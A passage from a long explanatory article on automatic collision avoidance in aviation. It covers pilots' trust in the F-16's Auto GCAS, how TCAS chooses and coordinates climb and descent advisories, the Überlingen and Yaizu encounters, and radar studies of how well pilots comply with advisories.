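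Landing is another gap in the system's protection. In June 2020, First Lieutenant David Schmitz misread the approach lights at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina on a first night qualification flight and struck an antenna short of the runway, damaging the landing gear. Schmitz died after the ejection seat malfunctioned, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The prototype of Auto GCAS would have been in standby because the gear was down. The same may be true of Captain William Dubois's crash, one of the two deaths that the grateful pilot of 2014 thought the system might have prevented. Dubois lost orientation on a landing approach, and the prototype would have been in standby if the gear was already down.

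### What pilots think of it

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so it protects only those willing to fly with it. Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work in trials and because its manoeuvre was much like the recovery pilots learn. They valued the converging chevrons on the head-up display, which showed when a takeover was near.

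These pilots knew the system far better than a pilot new to a squadron would. The interviews also produced themes rather than measurements, so they cannot show how much each factor matters.

The evidence from ordinary squadrons is anecdotal. Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. Several were angry that it had not come sooner because they had lost friends in crashes it might have prevented, so the sample was not neutral. One pilot, from a squadron that tests new equipment for the fleet, counted three needless recoveries in about 1,000 flight hours.

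That is a low rate, but real emergencies are much rarer. Suppose 600 equipped F-16s each fly 200 hours a year, for a total of 120,000 hours. At the test squadron's rate, they would have 360 needless recoveries a year, compared with one or two saves. The squadron probably flies closer to the limits than most, so the true number may be lower. Pilots still seem content with a system whose interventions are mostly unnecessary, perhaps because each pilot rarely experiences one and can cancel it with the paddle switch.

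Strafing caused most of the early complaints. In a strafing run, the pilot dives at a ground target, fires the gun and pulls up late. The test-squadron pilot told Jaros that the system intervenes if the aircraft is flying slowly in a shallow dive, because a slow aircraft cannot pull many g and a shallow run ends close to the ground. It also intervenes in steep dives above 500 knots. Pilots who keep to the prescribed speeds and angles have no trouble, although rising ground beyond the target triggered one automatic recovery in his squadron.

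Some of these complaints may be about warranted interventions. Captain George Houghton died in Utah in June 2009 on a night strafing run. According to Jaros, he flew the run correctly except that he did not pull up. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved was also strafing.

### Do pilots take more risks?

Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots may trust the system too much. A pilot who believes it will always intervene may fly more aggressively, or use the chevrons to judge how low they can go. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did before. If they do not, some saves will be from dives that pilots would not have flown without the system, and the count of saves will overstate the number of lives saved.

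The researchers raise this as a possibility but did not measure it. The indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. An automatic recovery ruins an attack by pulling the aircraft into a climb, so a pilot who wants to hit the target has good reason to avoid triggering one. The strafing complaints suggest that the system pushes pilots back towards the prescribed speeds and angles. And if pilots had come to rely on the system, saves should have become more frequent over the years, but publicly reported saves have become less frequent.

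None of this covers a pilot who uses the chevrons to fly lower than before without ever triggering a recovery. Such a pilot would lose safety margin on flights where the system is in standby. Researchers could settle the matter by using flight recorder data to compare the heights at which the same squadrons pulled out of the same types of attack before and after they received the system.

### Other aircraft

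Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force had planned in the mid-2010s. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 version first prompts the pilot to act, then takes over if the pilot does not respond. The F-35 programme office estimates that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. Lockheed Martin's count of saves does not yet include any F-35s.

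The F-22's preset altitude is a limitation because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. At 250 m/s, a recovery has to begin at about 46 metres in a 10-degree dive but about 1,550 metres in a vertical one. A floor set for the shallow dive would be too low to recover from the vertical one, and a floor high enough for the vertical dive would make normal low flying impossible. A high floor is workable for an aircraft that does most of its fighting at high altitude, but not for an F-16 on a strafing run.

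Older F-16s had analogue flight-control computers with no software to update, so engineers first had to add digital processor cards. Lockheed Martin expected those aircraft to receive the system in 2020, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 system as still being expanded and upgraded. The US Navy once judged that its warnings worked too well to justify automating the escape. It will now begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

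### Avoiding other aircraft

Mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses and happen disproportionately in training, when friendly fighters manoeuvre hard around each other. Burns's team therefore developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS). Like Auto GCAS, it intervenes only at the last moment, so pilots can practise close combat without interruption.

The software is harder to build because the obstacle also moves, so Auto ACAS has nine manoeuvres. Seven combine a roll with a pull, one pushes the nose down to pass beneath the other aircraft, and one holds course and locks the pilot out of the controls until the danger has passed. The two aircraft continually exchange their possible escape manoeuvres over a data link and agree on a compatible pair. In the tests, the link ran through a pod that F-16s often carry in training to record the flight for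 debriefing.

The team then merged the air and ground systems into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). They had to resolve conflicts between the systems' commands so that avoiding an aircraft would not send the fighter into a hill, or pulling up from the ground send it into another aircraft. The laboratory demonstrated the combined system in flight tests in 2017, but it still lacked a suitable data link. The link used for testing could not go into service, for technical and logistical reasons, and a replacement needs encryption and high data rates. A version for the F-35, developed with the United Kingdom, also lacked a suitable link. Price called the lack of a link the one remaining technical gap. The Office of the Secretary of Defense projected that closing this gap would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040.

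Auto GCAS needed no link or coordination between aircraft because it avoids the ground, and a pilot can load a map of the ground before takeoff. An air-to-air system that relies on such a link protects an aircraft only from others that carry compatible equipment. In July 2015 an F-16 on a training flight collided with a civilian Cessna, and a link between fighters would not have warned either pilot. The fighter pilot ejected, and both people in the Cessna died.

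## TCAS: a last-moment command that the pilot must fly

TCAS, which entered airline service in 1990, includes a data link through which two aircraft can coordinate their escapes. The US Air Force's air-to-air system still lacks such a link. TCAS typically instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crews have to fly the manoeuvres themselves. Even a timely, correct instruction has no effect unless at least one crew responds.

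### San Diego and Cerritos

Engineers began working on airborne collision avoidance after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA's guide to TCAS, the equipment of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but in normal airline flying it would have sounded too many needless alarms around busy airports. It also protected an aircraft only from others carrying the same equipment.

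On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 collided with a Cessna 172 near San Diego's airport, and 144 people died. The airline crew was responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic, but did not tell the controllers when it lost sight of the Cessna. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the accident investigators also blamed procedures that let controllers rely on the pilots' eyesight when they could have kept the aircraft apart by height or distance. The Cessna pilot contributed by leaving an assigned heading.

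In 1981 the FAA decided to build TCAS from an earlier project that used transponders, the radios that aircraft use to answer air traffic control radar. Harman (1989), in *TCAS*, describes a ground rule that the system had to work with existing transponders without modification. The first airliner to carry TCAS would therefore have immediate protection from most other aircraft.

Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours of passenger service in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots while observers judged the advisories. In a second trial, in 1987, the pilots could see the displays and act on them. In 1986, between the two trials, a DC-9 airliner collided with a private aircraft over Cerritos, California. Congress responded by making TCAS compulsory. Airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it in US airspace by the end of 1993. ICAO extended the requirement to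 large aircraft worldwide in 2003, and to those with more than 19 seats in 2005.

### Why TCAS does not steer

TCAS has no information about terrain, storms, controllers' instructions or aircraft without transponders. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives this as a major reason why regulators approved TCAS only as an advisory system. The pilot may know about these and can take them into account.

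Auto GCAS has the opposite limitation, since its map shows the ground but no aircraft. It can still take control fairly safely because a pull-up usually leads into empty sky, whereas TCAS often has to send one of the two aircraft down.

The pilot has little discretion. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' trade association IATA and Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, tells crews to follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts a controller. They may refuse if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take precedence. On most aircraft the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus offers a mode in which the autopilot can fly it.

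### Distance measured in seconds

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before a reply gives the distance, the reply usually contains the altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The bearing is too inaccurate to show whether a left or right turn would be safer, so TCAS commands only vertical manoeuvres. If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS can issue a traffic alert but no resolution advisory. It cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder, such as some gliders and ultralights.

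Older transponders all answer the same general call, and in busy airspace the replies from aircraft at similar distances overlap. TCAS therefore begins with a weak signal that only some transponders pick up. It then sends a series of stronger signals, each preceded by a pulse that silences most of the transponders that have just answered. TCAS also shares its frequencies with the ground radar that controllers use, so each unit counts the other TCAS units nearby and limits its own transmissions to leave transponders free to answer the radar.

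From successive replies, TCAS estimates the time to closest approach:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance between the aircraft}}{\text{speed at which that distance is shrinking}}$$

At airliners' usual cruising altitudes, the threshold for a resolution advisory is 35 seconds. Two jets meeting head-on at a combined 940 knots reach it when they are about nine nautical miles apart. If one is overtaking the other and flying 60 knots faster, they do not reach it until they are 0.6 nautical miles apart, which is uncomfortably close if either of them turns. TCAS therefore also treats a converging aircraft within 1.1 nautical miles at those altitudes as a threat, regardless of the time left.

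The vertical test is similar. The aircraft must be about to reach the same altitude, or already be within several hundred feet of it. TCAS issues an advisory only when both the horizontal and vertical tests are met.

TCAS issues a traffic alert 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach and a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before, with shorter times at lower altitudes. Longer times would give more protection but would also enlarge the airspace in which another aircraft sets off an alarm, and aircraft fly closer together near airports. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground.

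### Choosing a direction and a strength

TCAS first chooses between a climb and a descent. It projects the other aircraft forward in a straight line and calculates how far apart the two aircraft would be at closest approach after a standard climb and after a standard descent. Both calculations allow the pilot five seconds to respond, then assume a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

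TCAS usually chooses the direction that gives more separation. If that direction would take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, TCAS chooses the opposite direction, provided it gives enough separation.

TCAS then selects the weakest command that achieves the required separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute towards another, and TCAS requires 400 feet between them. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is just enough. The descending aircraft would have to level off if the other were 100 feet higher, and climb if the other were 200 feet higher.

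The current version, 7.1, has fewer gradations of command. The previous version announced partial reductions in vertical speed as "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots responded by climbing or descending faster. Version 7.1 replaces these commands with "Level off, level off", which can be a larger change than the encounter requires but is harder to misunderstand.

Weak commands matter because aircraft often fly in layers 1,000 feet apart, and a crew that climbs too far may enter the next layer. An analysis of radar data suggested that 300 feet of movement would be enough in 90 percent of cases. But the FAA's evaluation of TCAS in airline service in the early 1990s found that crews often moved much further and disrupted controllers' work.

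TCAS keeps recalculating after the first command. It can increase the commanded climb or descent rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse the direction, or command a level-off once the aircraft have enough vertical separation. For a reversal or an increased rate, it assumes that the pilot will respond within two and a half seconds and pull harder than for the first command, at 0.35 g.

### Agreeing who goes up

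If both aircraft carry TCAS, they must not both climb. Katz and colleagues describe a leader and a follower. The leader is the aircraft whose transponder has the lower address, a unique 24-bit number. Its TCAS selects a command first and sends the other aircraft a restriction such as "do not climb". The follower's TCAS can then select any command that meets this restriction, so it can still set how fast the aircraft descends.

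According to the FAA's more detailed account, one aircraft usually identifies the threat slightly earlier and chooses its direction first, whatever its address. If both aircraft choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher address reverses its choice. If the situation later changes, only the aircraft with the lower address can start a reversal.

Using the address to decide gives the same answer in both cockpits without negotiation. The number is arbitrary, so the choice may not suit the aircraft. The one with the lower address may be heavily loaded and slow to climb, for example. But even an imperfect pair of opposite manoeuvres is much better than two climbs.

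### The cost of a slow response

Suppose that two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and one crew receives a climb command $T$ seconds before closest approach. The pilot responds after $d$ seconds and accelerates upwards at $a$ until the aircraft is climbing at speed $v$. By closest approach, it has gained

$$h = v\left(T - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

The standard climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and an acceleration of 0.25 g is about 8 feet per second squared. With 25 seconds left, the aircraft gains about 460 feet if the pilot responds after the expected five seconds. If the pilot takes ten seconds, it gains about 335 feet, which is 25 feet less for each extra second of delay.

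The table applies the calculation to the FAA's thresholds. The last two columns assume that only one of the aircraft moves.

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic alert | Resolution advisory | Separation sought | Gain after 5 s delay | Gain after 10 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft | 210 ft | 85 ft |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft | 335 ft | 210 ft |
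| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft | 460 ft | 335 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft | 585 ft | 460 ft |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft | 710 ft | 585 ft |

A pilot who responds within five seconds gets the vertical separation TCAS aims for in every altitude band except the lowest, where the other aircraft must also maneuver or TCAS must command a faster climb. A pilot who takes ten seconds falls short in every band but one, though by only about 15 feet at higher altitudes. In the lowest band, a pilot who takes ten seconds gains only 85 feet. Safety analysts count anything closer than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally as a near mid-air collision.

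TCAS still acts much earlier than Auto GCAS, which acts when less than a second remains. In the 25-second case, a pilot could wait about 19 seconds before starting the standard climb and still clear the other aircraft by 100 feet, but only if the altitude reports were exact and the other aircraft flew perfectly straight. Real altimeters have errors, and if the other aircraft changes its vertical speed by only 500 feet per minute, it will be almost 300 feet from its predicted altitude after 35 seconds.

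Kuchar and Drumm simulated longer delays for the Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone whose pilot is on the ground. Collision risk rose sharply once the delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With very long delays, a collision could be more likely with TCAS than without it. One reason is that the drone may still be following an earlier command after TCAS has reversed it.

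### Over the Atlantic in July 2026

At about 01:22 UTC on 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus A321XLR flying from Recife, Brazil, to Madrid was heading towards an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 flying from Madrid to São Paulo. Both were at 36,000 feet on the same airway. According to Aero Corner's *Iberia and Air Europa Jets Take Evasive Action in Head-On Atlantic Near-Miss* (2026), they were flying in darkness about 70 nautical miles off Western Sahara.

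TCAS told the Airbus crew to descend and the Boeing crew to climb. The Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), and both continued safely. Spain's accident investigation authority opened an inquiry. La Voz de Lanzarote's *Un sistema anticolisión evitó un incidente entre dos aviones cerca de Canarias* (2026) reports that the public learned of the encounter a week later from SPICA, a Spanish controllers' union that wants more thorough safety analysis.

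European press reports cited in Cardoso (2026), *Colisão de dois aviões de passageiros entre Espanha e Brasil é evitada*, suggest that both crews were cleared to fly at 36,000 feet. If so, both were following instructions. Eastbound flights usually fly at odd thousands of feet, which would have put the Iberia flight at 35,000 or 37,000 feet, though ocean routes may have different rules. Radar does not cover much of the ocean, so controllers there rely heavily on crews keeping to their assigned altitudes, and also use satellite surveillance and periodic position reports.

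At typical cruising speeds, the aircraft would have been about nine miles apart at the 35-second threshold. A 500-foot descent at the standard rate takes about 27 seconds, including the five-second delay, which left only about eight seconds to spare. The two manoeuvres together gave 900 feet of separation, compared with the 600 feet that TCAS is designed to achieve at that altitude. Either one alone would probably have prevented a collision. Whether the aircraft would have collided without them depends on how precisely each was following the centre of the airway, but the pilots could have learned little about who should climb from seeing lights ahead in the dark.

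### How much TCAS reduces the risk

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold (a risk ratio of about 0.13) when one of the two aircraft carried it, and about 62-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both carried it and both crews followed their advisories.

The second figure depends heavily on whether both crews respond. In simulations of European traffic, Kuchar and Drumm found a similar risk ratio of 0.02 when both did, but 0.23 when one did not. If both crews respond, one manoeuvre may be enough even if the other is late or weak, so an error matters much more when only one crew manoeuvres.

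If one crew ignored its command in a tenth of encounters, the average risk ratio would therefore be about 0.04, twice the figure for perfect compliance. IATA and EUROCONTROL call the crew's actions the most important single factor in how well TCAS performs. Radar studies show that real responses often fall short of what the designers of TCAS assumed.

TCAS also causes some near collisions. It may choose the wrong direction if an aircraft reports the wrong altitude, and a command that was right when TCAS gave it can fail because another pilot manoeuvres. The FAA accepts that this happens, but estimates that the total number of critical near mid-air collisions with TCAS is less than a tenth of what it would be without it.

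The accident record is consistent with a large benefit from TCAS, but collisions are too rare to measure it. The present rate of about one collision in 650 million flight hours is a ten-year average, and it is based on about one collision, because the world's jets fly roughly that many hours in ten years. One more collision would have doubled the rate. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm put the rate at one in 100 million flight hours, already a tenth of the rate in 1970.

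Other safeguards improved over the same period. In the 1970s, radar began to show controllers the altitude of each aircraft, which made it possible to warn them automatically of converging flight paths. Traffic also grew. With eight times as much flying as in 1970, an aircraft would meet others about eight times as often if nothing kept them apart. Yet the collision rate fell almost a hundredfold, so all the safeguards together may have cut the underlying risk by something like 800-fold. If TCAS achieved its full 62-fold reduction, the other safeguards would account for a factor of about 13. This estimate is crude because traffic does not fly at random, but it is hard to reconcile with giving TCAS all the credit.

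### Why dense traffic causes needless commands

TCAS projects aircraft forward in straight lines, but pilots often intend to do something else. Suppose one aircraft is cruising level and another is climbing toward it at 3,000 feet per minute, planning to level off 1,000 feet below. When the climbing aircraft is 1,750 feet below, TCAS projects that it will reach the other's altitude in 35 seconds. If they are also converging horizontally, this meets the threshold for a resolution advisory, even though the pilot will level off safely 15 seconds later. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would level off before reaching the threshold.

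A sideways miss can also look like a collision. If two jets nine miles apart are on course to pass each other with two miles of horizontal separation, the distance between them shrinks only about 2.5 percent more slowly than if they were meeting head-on. Accurate bearings would distinguish the two cases, but TCAS measures bearing poorly.

Version 7.0 addressed both problems. It can delay a command to a level aircraft in case the other one levels off, and it suppresses commands when it can reliably determine that the aircraft will pass well to the side of each other. Kuchar and Drumm suggest that TCAS would work much better if it had the altitude at which the other pilot intends to level off.

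Near airports, aircraft may also fly close together on purpose. In clear weather, Boston's controllers let crews approach two parallel runways while keeping clear of each other by eye. TCAS has no information about this agreement and may order one crew to break off its approach at a busy moment. Between June 2005 and January 2006, Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston in roughly 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. The rate around European airports was typically about a tenth as high.

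Very few of these commands can have prevented a collision. If the risk in 2007 was one collision per 100 million flight hours and TCAS had cut it 50-fold, then without TCAS there would have been one every 2 million hours. Crews would therefore receive about 17,000 resolution advisories for each collision prevented at Boston's rate, or about 1,700 at the European rate.

The problem grows with traffic, because doubling the number of aircraft in the same airspace roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might trigger an advisory. The designers of TCAS planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, the highest density they expected over the following 20 years. Katz and colleagues explain that the alerts are hard to reduce now because the logic consists of many interacting if-then rules, and changing one can affect the collision risk unpredictably. Around 2010 the FAA began to support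 a replacement, ACAS X, whose designers specify penalties for collisions and alerts and let a computer work out the rules.

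## When pilots do not follow the command: Überlingen, radar studies and autopilot coupling

Better rules for choosing a command do not help if the crew does not follow it. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had given both crews compatible commands 36 seconds earlier, but only one crew obeyed TCAS, while the other obeyed an air traffic controller.

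### One controller, two workstations

Both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on a clear, moonless night, and their paths crossed at right angles. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, one was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, flying for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels. The other was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers and nine crew, flying from Moscow to Barcelona.

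A Swiss control centre in Zurich managed this part of German airspace. The German accident investigation bureau BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes how weak the earlier layers of protection had become. One controller was handling all the traffic while a colleague rested, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, which removed the visual warning of converging aircraft from the controller's screens, and the controller did not know this. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

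Meanwhile, the controller had to use a second desk to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen on another radio frequency. A faulty backup telephone took up more time. The controller had until 21:33:49 UTC to order the Tupolev to descend and keep the required distance between the aircraft at 36,000 feet, but gave the order a minute after that.

### The last 50 seconds

The sequence comes from BFU's report and its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

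| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert; the copilot has left the seat to use the lavatory | Traffic alert; the crew has been watching the Boeing on the TCAS display | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet; the call lasts nearly eight seconds |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Descend" | TCAS: "Climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | |
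| 21:34:58 | The captain disconnects the autopilot and starts down | | |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | |
| 21:35:03 | | Acknowledges | Repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "Increase descent"; the copilot is back | | |
| 21:35:13 | | | Reports traffic at two o'clock; the Boeing is at ten o'clock |
| 21:35:19 | Reports a "TCAS descent" | | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear |
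| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the copilot objects again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev crew had already committed to descending when they received the TCAS command to climb. They had been trying to locate the Boeing for more than a minute, so the controller's order to descend fitted what they expected. The instructor, who was in command, called for the descent before the controller had finished speaking. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

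Only the copilot, who sat behind the captain and had no official duties on that flight, questioned the descent. The pilot flying pulled back on the control column six seconds after the command, and for a moment the descent stopped getting steeper. The BFU thinks this was an adjustment to a hurried descent, although it could have been a late response to TCAS. When the controller repeated the order to descend, the pilot pushed the column forward again.

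The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

Every other combination of responses would have kept the aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL found in simulations that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. If both had ignored it, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing. If only the Tupolev crew had obeyed, a standard climb would have taken them about 700 feet above the Boeing. BFU acknowledges that the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Because TCAS works independently of the controller, it is protected from the controller's errors but can also contradict the controller's orders, so crews need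 to know beforehand which to follow.

Russia and Switzerland disputed parts of BFU's conclusions. Russia argued that the Tupolev crew could not have followed the climb command because they were at 35,500 feet and the controller had just reported traffic above them. But TCAS had issued the command about 17 seconds before that report, when the aircraft was still close to 36,000 feet. Russia also pointed out that the Boeing crew could hear the controller's orders to the Tupolev and had a chance to avoid the collision. This is a fairer point, although the Boeing's captain was flying alone for the first few seconds and was doing what the training required. Switzerland wanted BFU to add that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned altitude of 35,000 feet. Levelling off there might have left about 110 feet between the two aircraft.

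### Why TCAS did not reverse its commands

Both aircraft carried version 7.0 of TCAS, which was able to reverse a command that was no longer working. BFU lists the conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first command.
- At least four seconds remained before closest approach.
- The new direction promised more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

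The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS. But the two aircraft over Überlingen descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so neither got far enough below the other to satisfy the last condition. At the start, the Boeing was flying perhaps 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, which was enough for TCAS to command the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

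Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with the change and found that TCAS would have reversed its commands. The aircraft would then have missed each other if the Boeing crew had obeyed the reversal.

A later form of the change became part of version 7.1. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the new logic checks whether each is moving as commanded. When one is going the wrong way and the two are still converging, TCAS can reverse both commands. The crew that disobeyed then receives a command that matches what it is already doing, and the crew that obeyed has to change direction.

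The benefit depends on how quickly that crew reacts. Suppose both aircraft are at the same height and descending at 1,800 feet per minute when one receives a reversal command to climb. If its crew responds as quickly and firmly as TCAS assumes for a reversal, the aircraft will pass about 830 feet apart vertically if the command comes 20 seconds before they meet, or 280 feet if it comes ten seconds before. If the crew takes five seconds longer to respond in the ten-second case, the aircraft will pass only about 35 feet apart.

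### A near-collision 17 months earlier

A very similar sequence had nearly caused a much larger disaster near the Japanese city of Yaizu on 31 January 2001. A Japan Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a controller cleared one of the airline's Boeing 747s to climb through the DC-10's altitude. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, the aircraft were about ten miles apart when the controller noticed the conflict and told the 747 to descend. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission attributed this instruction to a mix-up between the two aircraft.

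At the same moment, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain could see the other aircraft's contrail, judged that descending would avoid a collision, and assumed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. Both aircraft descended. The DC-10's crew deployed the speed brakes to descend faster, as TCAS was by then commanding.

The crews of the two aircraft, which were carrying 677 people, avoided a collision by eye at the last moment. The DC-10's pilots pulled up, and the 747's crew steepened their descent and passed an estimated 130 feet below. Fullbrook (2002) reported a gap of 10 metres (about 33 feet). The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747 and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling. If the 747 had climbed as commanded, it would have been at 37,800 feet at closest approach, about 2,000 feet above where the aircraft actually passed.

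TCAS could not reverse its commands in this case either, because both aircraft carried the older version 6.04a, which did not allow a reversal in such an encounter.

The crews near Yaizu had excellent visibility and could see each other's aircraft, so darkness may not explain much of what happened over Überlingen. The Japanese investigators concluded that pilots at high speed and high altitude can hardly judge another aircraft's movement until it is very close. In both cases a crew trusted a controller who seemed to know the full situation but did not. The controllers in the Yaizu case had confused two flights, and the Zurich controller did not know that the Boeing was descending.

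### How the advisory came to outrank the controller

Pilots in 2002 could find support in the rules for either following or disregarding an advisory. Under ICAO's operating procedures, nothing should prevent pilots from using their best judgement. Another ICAO document warned clearly against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS called it a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's flight manual was inconsistent, because it forbade manoeuvres contrary to an advisory but also described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision.

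The Japanese commission published its report 11 days after the Überlingen collision. It asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots must comply with an advisory, and to warn them of the dangers of doing the opposite. In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow the advisory even if a controller gives a contrary order before, during or after it. ICAO then changed its procedures and now instructs pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, dates the change to November 2003.

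Giving the controller's orders priority over TCAS would not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Boeing crew had no order from the controller, so they would still have descended as TCAS commanded. A controller can speak to only one crew at a time, whereas TCAS coordinates its commands to both and updates its information every second. BFU adds that a pilot who overrules TCAS has no better information to base that decision on.

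Even with this rule, controllers may not know about an advisory until the crew finds time to report it. They must not try to redirect the aircraft after that report, but they can until then. The Boeing crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after the command, partly because the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically.

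### A year of advisories over Europe

Modern transponders send details of an advisory to the ground when a radar interrogates them. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of these messages to check how well pilots obey advisories. The data covered more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe and contained 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory.

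They examined each aircraft's first advisory if it lasted at least eight seconds, which left 1,176 advisories. Of these, 144 only required the pilot to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the messages lacked the detail needed to judge the response. The percentages at eight seconds therefore refer to the other 1,032.

The researchers compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the range that industry guidance allows. They counted a response as too weak if it fell short of the required speed, opposite if it went in the wrong direction, and excessive if it exceeded the allowed range. They repeated the check after 12 and 16 seconds for advisories that lasted long enough.

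| Response | After 8 s (1,032 advisories) | After 12 s (875) | After 16 s (706) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The eight-second test is harsh because a pilot in level flight who responds exactly as TCAS assumes takes 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, just missing the deadline. A pilot who is descending when TCAS commands a climb needs even longer. However, the radar may have received the message a few seconds after the advisory began, which would partly offset this by giving some crews more than eight seconds to respond.

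The wrong-way responses are less alarming than they look. About nine in ten (315 of 348) were to commands to level off, which TCAS often gives to crews who are already about to do so. *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) interprets these as cases where the crew increased the vertical speed instead of reducing it. But the test ignored the starting vertical speed, so it probably also counted crews who were reducing it too late. At least 119 of the 315 responses were no longer in the wrong direction four seconds later.

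The responses to climb and descend commands are more worrying. Crews followed only 24 percent of these commands after eight seconds, and 61 percent of the responses were too weak. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, the share followed was still only 26 percent. This may be partly because a good response often ends the first advisory early. Once the aircraft have enough separation, TCAS replaces "climb" with "level off", so the climb commands that last longest probably include many that crews flew badly.

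Failing to follow a strengthened or reversed command is the worst case for safety, because TCAS issues one only when the original manoeuvre is not working. In the study, more than half of the responses to these commands were too weak or in the wrong direction. Only five of the second advisories that lasted at least eight seconds were reversals, and crews flew two of them correctly. Five cases are far too few to establish a rate, but version 7.1's remedy for Überlingen depends on crews following reversals.

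Radar is an imperfect way to measure how well crews follow advisories, because the position data refresh only about every four seconds and the tracking software smooths altitude and vertical speed to give controllers a steady picture. Flight recorders would be much more accurate, but airlines seldom share what they learn from them. Michalski and Drozdowski also tried a more lenient method that gave crews credit for a large change of vertical speed still in progress. They found that measured compliance depended on the method, the type of advisory and how long it lasted, but that crews failed to follow a substantial number of advisories correctly.

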